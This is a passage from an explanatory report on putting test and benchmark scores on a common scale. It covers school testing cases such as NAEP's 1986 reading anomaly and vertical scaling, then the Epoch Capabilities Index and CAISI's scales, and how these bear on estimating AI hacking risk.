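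Regression, which would predict scores on one benchmark from scores on the other, cannot be used to link them because it is not symmetric. If the correlation is 0.8, a score two standard deviations above the mean on the first test predicts a score 1.6 standard deviations above the mean on the second. Predicting back from 1.6 gives 1.28, not the original 2. Regression pulls extreme scores towards the average each time, which is sensible for prediction but unsuitable for a common scale.

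Equity is the most demanding condition. The Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) explains it as meaning that test-takers should not care which of the two tests they take. Kolen and Brennan's textbook on equating uses a formal version, which requires people of the same ability to have the same distribution of converted scores on either test. Equal averages are not enough, because a person who is likely to fail has a better chance of passing a test with more random variation.

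Population invariance is easier to check. The analyst calculates the link separately for different groups, such as boys and girls, and compares the results. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) introduced two measures of how much such links differ. *Coming to Terms*, a chapter on linking from the US National Academies, notes that research gives reason to expect the same link in every group only when the tests are very similar. For AI benchmarks, the groups could be models from different developers.

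A deliberately harder test violates the requirements of equal reliability and equity. Suppose an old test has 40 items of difficulty 0, a new test has 40 items of difficulty 3, and the two are linked without error. A test-taker with an ability of 0 has a standard error of 0.32 logits on the old test and 0.74 on the new one. For a test-taker with an ability of 3, the two errors are reversed.

The choice of test therefore matters even though the link is perfect, because a weak candidate is more likely to pass the harder test. Suppose the pass mark is an ability of 1. On the old test, the test-taker with an ability of 0 needs 30 correct answers to pass and has about a 1 in 900 chance of getting them by luck. On the new test, five correct answers are enough, and the chance is about 1 in 25.

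A harder test can still meet the other three conditions, though none is guaranteed. It may measure the same skill, its link to the easier test may be symmetric, and that link may be the same in every group. Moses reserves the term equating for tests built to the same specifications, where any differences in difficulty are unintended. By this standard, a harder benchmark can be linked to a saturated one but not equated with it.

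New York observes a similar limit. It equates each year's Grade 5 test with earlier Grade 5 tests, but does not put the Grade 5 and Grade 6 tests on a common scale. A score of 450 is the threshold for proficiency in both grades, but the Education Department warns against comparing scores between them.

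## School tests whose links failed or were refused

New York's conversion relies on an anchor question being as hard this year as it was when earlier pupils answered it. The 1986 US national reading test shows how a question's difficulty can change even when its wording stays the same.

### The 1986 reading results

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a federal survey of what American pupils know. It tests a representative sample and publishes results for the country and for large groups, but not for individuals. Each pupil gets a booklet with a few short blocks of questions, and different pupils get different blocks, so NAEP can cover a wide range of material without long tests.

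NAEP's 1986 reading test reused questions from 1984, but its results were hard to believe. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports a substantial fall in scores among 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. This was apparently the first such abnormal result in NAEP's 18-year history, according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988). NAEP delayed its report by more than five months.

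The US Education Department appointed a panel of 15 experts to investigate, led by Edward Haertel of Stanford University. Rothman (1988) describes their findings in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*. Pupils took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and had to answer more background questions. The gap between weak and strong pupils was also much wider than in 1984. Most of the panel concluded that the changes in the test had probably lowered weaker pupils' scores and pulled the average down. If so, adding the same number of points to every 1986 score would not have made the scores comparable with those from 1984.

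The panel also suspected that the 1984 results were too high. School reforms in 1983, such as stricter graduation requirements, may have temporarily increased dropouts, which would have raised the average score of the 17-year-olds who remained.

One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, disagreed. She argued that the decline was real and that the move away from phonics (teaching children to read by sounding out letters) may have harmed weak readers. Haertel replied that curricula do not change fast enough to explain such a large fall in two years.

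To settle the matter, NAEP gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to comparable samples of pupils in 1988. It called this a bridge. Since the pupils were alike and took the tests in the same year, any difference between the two sets of results would have to come from the tests.

Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded that the large declines first reported probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context (summarized in Rothman, 1990, *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*). Their new analysis still showed a slight decline from 1984 to 1986 at all three ages, but scores returned to the 1984 level in 1988. They did not fully understand this remaining dip, and NAEP again left the 1986 results out of its report on trends. The quick recovery makes Chall's explanation less likely, because a decline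 caused by years of different teaching would be unlikely to disappear in two years.

The researchers found several very small effects, none of which could have produced the fall alone. Such effects can add up. Suppose that five changes to a test each lower pupils' success rate on the shared questions by one percentage point, so that it falls from 60% to 55%. An analyst who assumes that the questions are as hard as before will conclude that the pupils are about 0.2 logits weaker.

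Zwick and colleagues drew a rule from the episode: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended that NAEP use new questions to measure long-term trends only after those questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

For AI benchmarks, the equivalent mistake would be to keep the tasks but change the time limit, tools or instructions. Evaluators can run a bridge study more easily than NAEP could, because they can test the same AI models under both the old and new conditions. Without such a study, they cannot tell how much of a score difference comes from the change in conditions.

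### Congress asks for a common scale

In 1997, President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests of fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics. Some opponents thought new tests were unnecessary because statistical links might make results from existing tests comparable. Congress therefore asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether state and commercial tests could share one scale with each other and with NAEP.

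A National Research Council committee concluded in *Uncommon Measures* (1999) that a single scale for the full range of existing tests was infeasible. It also rejected converting individual pupils' scores on all these tests to the NAEP scale. Limiting the scale to a few tests would not help much unless those tests were very similar.

The committee accepted that analysts can calculate a link between almost any two tests. As the National Research Council points out, they could even produce a formula that converts reading scores into mathematics scores, but nobody could say what the converted scores meant. The committee therefore called a link feasible only if people could draw valid conclusions from it at a reasonable cost. That depends on the tests' content, format and margins of error, and on how people use the results and the consequences, so a link can be good enough for one purpose and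 misleading for another.

Question format alone can greatly change how many pupils reach a given level. In one subject in 1990, 78% of pupils would have reached NAEP's "basic" level or higher if only the multiple-choice questions had counted, but only 3% would have if only the questions requiring long written answers had counted. This was the most extreme case, but the differences in other NAEP assessments were also substantial.

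### Different links for different groups

The committee's strongest evidence came from earlier attempts to link tests to NAEP. In one, Kadriye Ercikan linked the California Achievement Test, a commercial mathematics test, to NAEP separately in four states. A score of 56, about average for an eighth-grader, corresponded to 254 on the NAEP scale in one state and to 260, 268 and 274 in the others. A pupil who ranked as average nationally under the first state's link would rank ahead of 72% of pupils under the fourth state's.

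Other studies compared links for different groups within a state, or for different years. The table gives the differences between these links, measured in standard deviations of NAEP scores. One standard deviation is 30 to 35 points.

| Test linked to NAEP | Links compared | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| California Achievement Test | Four states | 0.18–0.6 |
| Stanford Achievement Test, low scores | Girls and boys | About 0.3 |
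| Stanford Achievement Test, high scores | Girls and boys | Almost none |
| North Carolina's state test | Two ethnic groups | About 0.28 |
| Tests in four states | 1990 and 1992 | 0–0.15 |

These figures need care because Ercikan matched the score distributions of the two tests without requiring the same pupils to take both. The states also used slightly different versions of the commercial test, and their pupils may have differed in motivation. Nobody could tell which of these differences caused the links to diverge. Common-model linking avoids some of these problems because the same AI models take both benchmarks.

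But in North Carolina, the links for the two ethnic groups differed even though the same 2,824 pupils answered questions from both the state test and NAEP. The committee thought the statistical method might explain some of the gap, but estimated that using one link for everyone would still misplace the groups by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on average.

A different problem arose in a study of more than 8,000 military applicants who took both the armed forces' entrance test and a NAEP mathematics test. The link placed recruits much lower on the NAEP scale than their standing on the entrance test would suggest, even though separate links for low- and high-scoring applicants agreed closely. The applicants knew that the NAEP results would not affect them, and the researchers suspected that they had not tried hard. A similar error could arise with AI models if an evaluator gave them ample time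 and good tools on one benchmark but not on the other. The second benchmark would then appear harder than it is.

### Averages and individual scores

Some links predicted group results well. One study used NAEP results to predict how Minnesota eighth-graders would do on an international test, and the committee compared the predictions with the students' actual results.

| Minnesota eighth-graders | Predicted from NAEP | Actual |
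|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, in the top tenth internationally | 6% | 7% |
| Mathematics, in the top half internationally | 62% | 57% |
| Science, in the top tenth internationally | 16% | 20% |
| Science, in the top half internationally | 69% | 67% |

The committee found this encouraging, though it covered only one state and one grade. Predictions for individual pupils were far less accurate. Don McLaughlin linked four state mathematics tests to NAEP, using pupils who had taken both. When he predicted a pupil's NAEP score from the state test, the 95% margin spanned more than 70 points, about two standard deviations. He concluded that the links could not support individual scores.

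McLaughlin separated two sources of this error. In most of the states, measurement error from the short NAEP test had a standard deviation of 9 or 10 points, and error from predicting one test's scores from the other's had a standard deviation of 16 to 20 points. Even with no measurement error on NAEP, the 95% margin would span more than 60 points.

This distinction matters for harm probabilities because an evaluator looks them up for one AI model at a time. Running the model many times reduces measurement error, but it doesn't reduce the error that arises when a model is better at one benchmark's tasks than its results on the other would suggest. A link that works well for the average of twenty models can therefore be badly wrong for the one model the evaluator is worried about.

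### Links that became outdated

A link that works at first can also become inaccurate later. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP. Schools had reason to prepare pupils for the state test, which could bring rewards or sanctions, but little reason to prepare them for NAEP. According to the National Research Council, the state test in effect becomes easier for each new group of pupils, while NAEP stays about as hard as before. A link based on earlier years therefore overestimates how later pupils would do on NAEP. In Connecticut, a link between a state test and a commercial test began to change within two years, and researchers expected it to drift further for the same reason.

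AI developers can create the same problem by training models for a well-known benchmark. A given score on that benchmark would then no longer correspond to the same score on a less familiar one as it did for older models, so a link based on those models would be out of date.

In the early 1970s, the Anchor Test Study linked eight commercial reading tests, which together made up almost 90% of the reading tests that states were using. The project had a $1 million contract. It tested about 200,000 pupils to set national norms and 21 further groups of about 5,000 each to build the links. It put individual scores on one scale with reasonable accuracy, although the relationships between tests differed by racial group. But publishers had changed the tests by the time the results came out, so the links were obsolete.

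California later considered a similar system that would let each school district choose its own test. According to an interim report from the National Academies, the state received more than 40 tests for comparison and abandoned the plan as too complex. Critics had also warned that, with money depending on the results, districts could pick whichever test best matched what they already taught. California chose a single statewide test instead.

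*Uncommon Measures* allows some links. Publishers routinely connect new editions of a test to old ones, and the committee accepted that this generally works, even after some changes in content. When Virginia changed from one commercial test to another in 1997, its testers linked only the subjects in which the two tests were similar enough. The predictions were close for the state as a whole but varied considerably between districts. The committee advised stating the purpose of a link in advance, setting a target for its accuracy, and checking it across groups and over time. The National Assessment Governing Board (2023), which sets policy for NAEP, still referred its members to the report 24 years later.

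### Scales that run across school grades

Congress wanted to connect tests for pupils of the same age. A successor benchmark is more like a test for a higher grade, because it is harder by design. Vertical scaling places tests for successive grades on one scale, so a school can measure how much a pupil has learned between, say, third and sixth grade.

A third-grader can answer few sixth-grade questions, so test publishers usually work one grade at a time. Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Modeling to the Creation of a Vertical Score*, give the example of a fourth-grade and a fifth-grade reading test with 50 questions each, 15 of which appear in both. The analyst uses the 15 shared questions to convert the fifth-grade scale to the fourth-grade scale. Other shared questions connect the fifth grade to the sixth, and so on. To express a sixth-grader's ability on the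 fourth-grade scale, the analyst applies both conversions in turn. Suppose they are:

grade 5 value = 1.1 × grade 6 value + 0.7

grade 4 value = 1.1 × grade 5 value + 0.8

A sixth-grader with an ability of 2.00 on the sixth-grade scale is at 2.90 on the fifth-grade scale and 3.99 on the fourth-grade scale.

If the multiplier in the second conversion should have been 1.0, the correct result would be 3.70, and the estimate would be 0.29 logits too high. For a fifth-grader with an ability of 2.00 on the fifth-grade scale, the same mistake adds only 0.20 logits. An error in one link therefore affects every grade beyond it, and an error in the multiplier grows as abilities rise.

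Chance errors also accumulate. If each link has a standard error of 0.1 logits and the errors are independent, the standard error of the whole chain is 0.2 logits after four links and 0.3 after nine. It grows slowly because some errors cancel. If the same flaw makes every link 0.1 logits too high, the chain is 0.4 logits too high after four links and 0.9 after nine.

Guessing can cause such a flaw. A test-taker whose ability is 3 logits below the difficulty of a set of four-option multiple-choice questions would have about a 5% chance of answering each one correctly without guessing, but a 29% chance with guessing. The one-parameter formula ignores guessing, so it places this test-taker only 0.9 logits below the questions and makes the hard test look 2.1 logits easier than it is. Briggs and Weeks report that this weakness appears to have been the main problem in earlier attempts to use the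 one-parameter formula for vertical scales. Free-response hacking tasks largely avoid this problem, but a chain that includes multiple-choice benchmarks may not.

### How the method changes apparent growth

Until the mid-1980s, vertical scales based on item response theory often showed pupils' abilities becoming more alike as they moved up through the grades. Older statistical methods generally showed the opposite. Psychometricians later suspected that the narrowing came from the computer programs of the time, which could estimate very low and very high abilities poorly. Newer programs have shown no consistent pattern, so the narrowing may have reflected the method rather than a real change in the pupils.

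Briggs and Weeks studied the effect of such choices using Colorado's reading tests from 2003 to 2006. They built eight vertical scales from the same answers by combining two options for each of three decisions, and they considered all eight combinations defensible. The first decision was whether to use the one-parameter or the three-parameter formula. The second was whether to calibrate every test separately before linking them or to calibrate some of them together. The third was whether to estimate abilities from the answers alone or to add an assumption about how abilities are distributed, which pulls estimates towards the average.

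All eight scales showed pupils improving, with smaller gains in the later grades, but the size of the improvement depended on the method. The three-parameter formula with separate linking showed the most growth, and the one-parameter formula the least. Even after Briggs and Weeks adjusted for the scales' different spreads, two scales could differ by 10 to 20% of a standard deviation in the growth from one grade to the next.

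The order of the results was much more stable. Briggs and Weeks used each scale to estimate how much schools had contributed to their pupils' progress, and the estimates had an average correlation of 0.95. Labels with fixed cut-offs were less reliable. When two of the scales were compared in grade 5, 155 of 950 schools were labelled average on one and above or below average on the other.

If stretching the scale moves the old tasks and the AI models together, each model stays between the same two rows of a harm table. But to extend the table above its last row, an evaluator needs to know how far beyond that row a model is, and that distance depends on the method. An error in the link is worse because it moves models tested on the new benchmark relative to the old tasks, which can put them in the wrong row.

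Distances at the top of a scale are especially open to dispute. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* replaces one of the usual assumptions of item response theory with one closer to the everyday meaning of "ability". Under that alternative, standard scales are compressed at the upper end, so they understate the strongest pupils' gains. Test results cannot determine which assumption is right, because the unit of the scale is a convention.

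### When the skill changes with the grade

A more basic objection is that tests for different grades measure different skills. Third-grade mathematics is mostly arithmetic, while later grades add algebra and geometry. Psychometricians call this change in what the tests measure "construct shift."

Suppose arithmetic counts for 80% of a third-grade test and algebra for 20%, and that these proportions gradually reverse by the eighth grade. The mix changes by only 12 percentage points a year, so tests for neighbouring grades are similar. Suppose also that a pupil improves by one logit in arithmetic and not at all in algebra. If ability is the weighted average of the two skills, the pupil gains 0.8 logits on the third-grade mix and 0.2 on the eighth-grade mix. A single scale expresses both gains in the same unit, although that unit reflects a different mix of skills in each grade.

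*Distorting Value Added* (Martineau, 2006) shows mathematically how this affects estimates of how much teachers and schools contribute. An effective teacher can appear ineffective because the pupils are working at a level that the test for their grade does not measure well. In the example, an eighth-grade teacher whose pupils catch up on arithmetic would get little credit for it. The estimates can also credit or blame later teachers for the effects of earlier ones. Martineau finds that such distortions affect most educators and that the estimates are valid only under very restrictive conditions.

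The more sceptical group of experts in the malware study had a similar concern about hacking exercises. If a successor benchmark tests AI models on whole attacks instead of isolated exercises, it changes the skill being measured as well as the difficulty. A link could still produce a single scale across both benchmarks, but a score near the top would reflect a different mix of skills from the one the experts had in mind.

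Vertical scales are easiest to defend over short spans. Neighbouring grades share much of their content and need only one link, so the skill being measured should change little and little error should accumulate. *Validation of longitudinal achievement constructs* (2014), published by the testing company NWEA, cites a study by Wang and Jiao that supports a constant construct across the grades of one vertically scaled test, but acknowledges that few studies have examined whether the construct stays constant across both grades and time. This evidence is too limited to assume that any two neighbouring tests measure the same thing, particularly when a new benchmark differs from the old one in format as well as difficulty.

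Martineau identifies one use that avoids construct shift, in which pupils take a test of fourth-grade content at the end of third grade and again at the end of fourth. Both results then refer to the same mix of skills. An evaluator could likewise run older and newer AI models on the successor benchmark. This would measure progress on the harder tasks without any link, but the elicited harm probabilities would still apply only to the old tasks.

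## The Epoch Capabilities Index: benchmarks joined by shared models

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They joined the benchmarks through shared models (common-model linking), whereas vertical scales in schools join the tests for neighbouring grades through shared questions. Epoch AI, the research organization where most of the team works, publishes an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

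The scale runs from benchmarks that the best models have saturated to ones on which they solve almost nothing. A harm table would need to link benchmarks across the same kind of gap.

### One number per model, two per benchmark

The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the S-shaped curve of item response theory, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The equation is the two-parameter formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single item and an average score in place of a chance of success.

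The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and it depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from solving few to solving most, so the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow slope.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 points on the published index. WeirdML contains unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI contains abstract visual puzzles.

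| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at 140 points | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 points | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 points | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar strength better, but only within a narrow range. WeirdML covers a wider range less sharply.

The formula gives each AI model a single capability score for everything from geography to hacking. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but they wanted to find out how well the simplest version would work.

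### Fitting the formula

Ho and colleagues had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the pairings, or roughly seven scores per model. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Epoch produced some of the scores itself under consistent conditions. The rest came from outside sources, which often used different set-ups for different models on the same benchmark.

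A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. This usually takes a few seconds.

The zero and the unit of any such scale are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Using a different benchmark as the reference changed the estimates very little.

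For the published index, Epoch has since replaced this method with a Bayesian fit, which gives each model a range of plausible capabilities as well as an average. WinoGrande no longer has a special role. Epoch now sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit in the original paper therefore equals roughly 24 to 29 points, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

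Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the whole scale is refitted as new results arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even if its own scores have not changed. An evaluator who attached a harm probability to a value of 145 would therefore need to keep the edition of the index that the value came from, because 145 might represent a slightly different level of skill in a later edition.

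### Comparing models that share no benchmark

Two models can be compared even if no benchmark has tested both, provided that other models connect them. Here is an invented example with three benchmarks of rising difficulty, all with a slope of 1:

| AI model | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | – | – |
| Intermediate A | 80% | 30% | – |
| Intermediate B | – | 75% | 20% |
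| Strong | – | – | 60% |

The logarithm of the odds gives each model's distance from a benchmark's difficulty. On the easy benchmark, the weak model is at −0.41 and A is at 1.39, so A is 1.79 units more capable. On the medium benchmark, B is 1.95 units above A, and on the hard one, the strong model is 1.79 units above B. Adding these gaps puts the strong model 5.53 units above the weak one.

With real data the slopes are unknown, so an analyst needs scores on both benchmarks from at least two models of different strength to tell whether the two scales have the same unit.

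The comparison also depends on how typical the intermediate models are. Suppose B is unusually good at the kind of task in the hard benchmark and scores 40% on it instead of 20%. The strong model then appears 0.98 units less capable, although its own score hasn't changed. With many intermediate models, such peculiarities partly cancel out, unless the models share them, for example because one company trained them all in a similar way.

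GPT-5 mini is an example of an intermediate model. Epoch AI lists it at 142 points, with 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a school mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. These two scores help connect models tested only on OTIS Mock AIME with models tested only on FrontierMath.

If few models connect two groups of benchmarks, the groups' scores can end up on different scales. Anthropic's own version of the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of unofficial notes, the internal and public results are so sparsely connected that Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

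### Scores near the floor and the ceiling

An intermediate model helps link two benchmarks only if its scores on both are clear of the floor and the ceiling. Near either limit, the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty is too uncertain to show how much harder one benchmark is than the other.

The published index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. This keeps out models whose position would be mostly guesswork, but it does not guarantee that any two benchmarks have a model that scores in this range on both. For a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, scores between 10% and 90% span about 21 index points. If an old benchmark and its successor both have this slope, with difficulties of 145 and 160, only models between about 150 and 155 score in the usable range on both.

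Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, or roughly 13 to 16 index points. At that pace, the best models would pass through the shared range in less than six months. But evaluators can also run smaller or older models on the new benchmark, provided those models solve at least some of its tasks.

The ceiling may also be lower than 100%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 software vulnerabilities that an AI model must exploit to run its own code. Its creators estimate that only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities allow this, so Epoch set the ceiling at 65%. A model that scored 60% would then be at 92% of the achievable maximum and close to saturation. An analyst who assumed a ceiling of 100% would place that model about two logits too low.

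### Why new benchmarks look too hard

Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models have done well on them, so most of the scores fall on the flat lower part of the curve. The difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are also much less certain than those for older ones.

Low scores don't clearly show whether a benchmark is very hard with a shallow slope or less hard with a steep one. Suppose two models with capabilities of 2.2 and 2.6 score 1% and 2% on a new benchmark. Fitting both results gives a slope of 1.76 and a difficulty of 4.8. If the weaker model had scored 0.5% instead, the slope would be 3.50 and the difficulty 3.7. A change of half a percentage point, which could easily be chance, lowers the estimated difficulty by 1.1 units, or two years of progress at the measured pace.

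This example shows how uncertain the difficulty is, but not the direction of the error. Ho and colleagues judge that the error likely tends towards overestimation.

The problem affects any successor benchmark, because the benchmark is new and hard when an evaluator first needs the link. If the evaluator sets its difficulty 1.1 units too high, a model that later solves half its tasks and has saturated all the older benchmarks will appear 1.1 units too capable. The harm table will then give too high a probability.

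Before such a model exists, the same error is falsely reassuring, because it makes the day when an AI model can solve half of the new tasks look two years further away than it is. The remedy is to refit the link once several models have scored in the middle of the range. Until then, a link to a successor benchmark is best treated as provisional.

### Where one number is not enough

Ho and colleagues checked the formula by comparing its predictions with the actual scores. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Across all the data, the typical error was about ten percentage points.

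Some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where pictures were taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on programming and Google DeepMind more on tasks involving images.

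Ho and colleagues report that Greg Burnham found a similar pattern in essentially the same data. He used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences in scores. Two were enough. The first roughly matches the general capability in the index. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

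A second dimension can distort a link. Suppose Claude models perform half a unit above their general level on programming tasks, and another company's models perform half a unit below theirs. If an analyst links a new programming benchmark through Claude models alone, its estimated difficulty will be one unit lower than if the analyst had used only the other company's models. The link then fails the test of population invariance, as the links between state tests and NAEP did.

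Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers train their models for particular benchmarks. They compared benchmarks on which leading developers publish results with other benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, so the test is inconclusive.

The index also depends on how its makers divide tasks into benchmarks. If they split one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, its tasks count about twice as much, even though there are no new data. Suppose a model's capability is estimated at 2.0 from each of three benchmarks and 3.0 from a fourth. With equal weights, the overall estimate is 2.25. Splitting the fourth benchmark in two raises the overall estimate to 2.40.

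A fit based on individual questions would avoid this, because each question would count once however the analyst grouped them. Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks do not publish question-level results.

For its June 2026 analysis of hacking skills, Epoch counted the four difficulty levels of a British government test suite as four benchmarks. For another benchmark, ExploitBench, it considered entering each of the 41 vulnerabilities separately but decided to use their average score.

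### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

According to Epoch's FAQ, the index is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that benchmark results can show which of two models is better, but that the size of the gap between them comes from the curve the analyst assumes.

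Ho and colleagues' own tests support the point. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well (an R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864), so the data do not show which shape is right. Going from 70% to 90% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 70% if the straight line is used, but 1.6 times as much if the S-shaped curve is used.

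Lewis considers this problem fairly minor because either curve would give much the same overall picture. The changing mix of benchmarks is a more serious concern. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where newer models are strong. In Lewis's analysis, the slopes of these benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. A step near the top of the scale may therefore reflect a different mix of skills from a step near the bottom, as when algebra gradually replaces arithmetic in school tests. Lewis describes the evidence for this as far from conclusive.

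The scale does not always match people's impressions of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 is about 0.6 units above GPT-3 and GPT-5 is about 1 unit above GPT-4, yet many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that sparse data on the older models may have distorted the first figure. Lewis argues that the distances result from modelling assumptions and need not match anyone's sense of progress.

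Ho and colleagues had recognized that a capability of 2.65 means little by itself. To give the scale a practical meaning, they compared it with time horizons measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and used the others to check it. The R² was 0.85, and the formula was

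time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

One unit of capability therefore multiplies the time horizon by 40. Doubling the horizon takes 0.19 units, or about five points on the published index, which agrees with the figure in Epoch's FAQ. The index also predicted time horizons better than most of the eighteen individual benchmarks that had enough data to compare. The median R² for those benchmarks was 0.62.

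This partly answers the objection. Over the range that the data cover, equal steps on the scale correspond to roughly equal multiples of task length. But each doubling may not be an equally large advance. Lewis gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. That increase is 1.3 doublings, but in minutes it is larger than all earlier progress in AI combined.

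Lewis also suggests that the two measures agree because the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty. If so, steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons, and the doublings would reflect how human task times rise with difficulty as much as how AI improves.

For a harm table, the dispute matters mainly above the last row, where an evaluator might extrapolate from the rows below. If the estimated risk rose by ten percentage points over the last ten index points, neither the index nor the time horizons give any reason to expect it to rise by another ten percentage points over the next ten index points.

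### General capability and hacking skill

A general index is useful for ranking AI models overall and for noticing when a new one is well ahead of the rest, but it is a weak measure of a particular dangerous skill. According to Epoch's FAQ, a highly specialized model can receive a low value despite being very capable in its field.

Hacking is a particular gap in the general index, which includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* acknowledges. Cybench was one of the 38 benchmarks in the original paper, but most of the models in the data had low scores on it, so the data gave little information about its upper half.

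Suppose an evaluator predicted a model's Cybench score from its general capability and was off by ten percentage points, the typical error across all benchmarks. On Cybench, this is four tasks out of 40. In the malware table, most of the increase in estimated risk falls between scores of about 74% and 88%, so an error of this size could move the model across most of that range.

Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in that field. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general value of 160. For the cybersecurity index, Epoch first adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and refits the scale.

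Epoch scales all these indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. They can therefore show a sudden jump in hacking skill, but not whether that skill has grown faster than general capability over several years.

In June 2026, Epoch used a cyber index of about fifteen benchmarks to assess Claude Mythos Preview, which had solved every Cybench task Anthropic gave it. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. Some observers had seen little difference between it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch says this is because some of the comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and many used nearly saturated benchmarks. Newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed a clear gap.

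A linked scale is valuable here because it combines old results with new ones. But the cyber index mostly measures how well AI models exploit known weaknesses. Finding unknown weaknesses is a different skill, and Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark that tests it in source code. The evidence that Mythos Preview had made a large advance in this skill was also less clear. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, the model found one minor vulnerability, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at this than earlier tools.

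An attacker needs both skills, so if an AI model is much better at one than the other, a high value on the cyber index could overstate what the model adds to an attack. The malware table concerns another skill. None of the benchmarks Epoch describes is specifically about writing malware, so an evaluator would still have to judge how far skill at exploiting software carries over to writing malware.

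## The US government's question-level scale for AI models

Epoch's index starts from average scores, but CAISI, the US center whose Cybench scores appear above, has built a similar scale from AI models' results on individual tasks. It uses the scale mainly to compare American and Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds a separate scale for hacking. That scale includes Cybench, the benchmark behind the malware table, along with harder benchmarks.

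### DeepSeek V4 Pro on the scale

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download and run. To place it on the scale, CAISI fitted the one-parameter formula to the results of 35 AI models on the tasks of 16 benchmarks, estimating one ability for each model and one difficulty for each task. The benchmarks covered hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

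CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. This keeps a benchmark with hundreds of tasks from dominating a small one, but it makes individual tasks count unequally. Each of the 30 questions in OTIS-AIME has almost twice the weight of each of the 58 questions in SMT, another mathematics test. The grouping of tasks into benchmarks therefore affects the results, as it does in Epoch's index.

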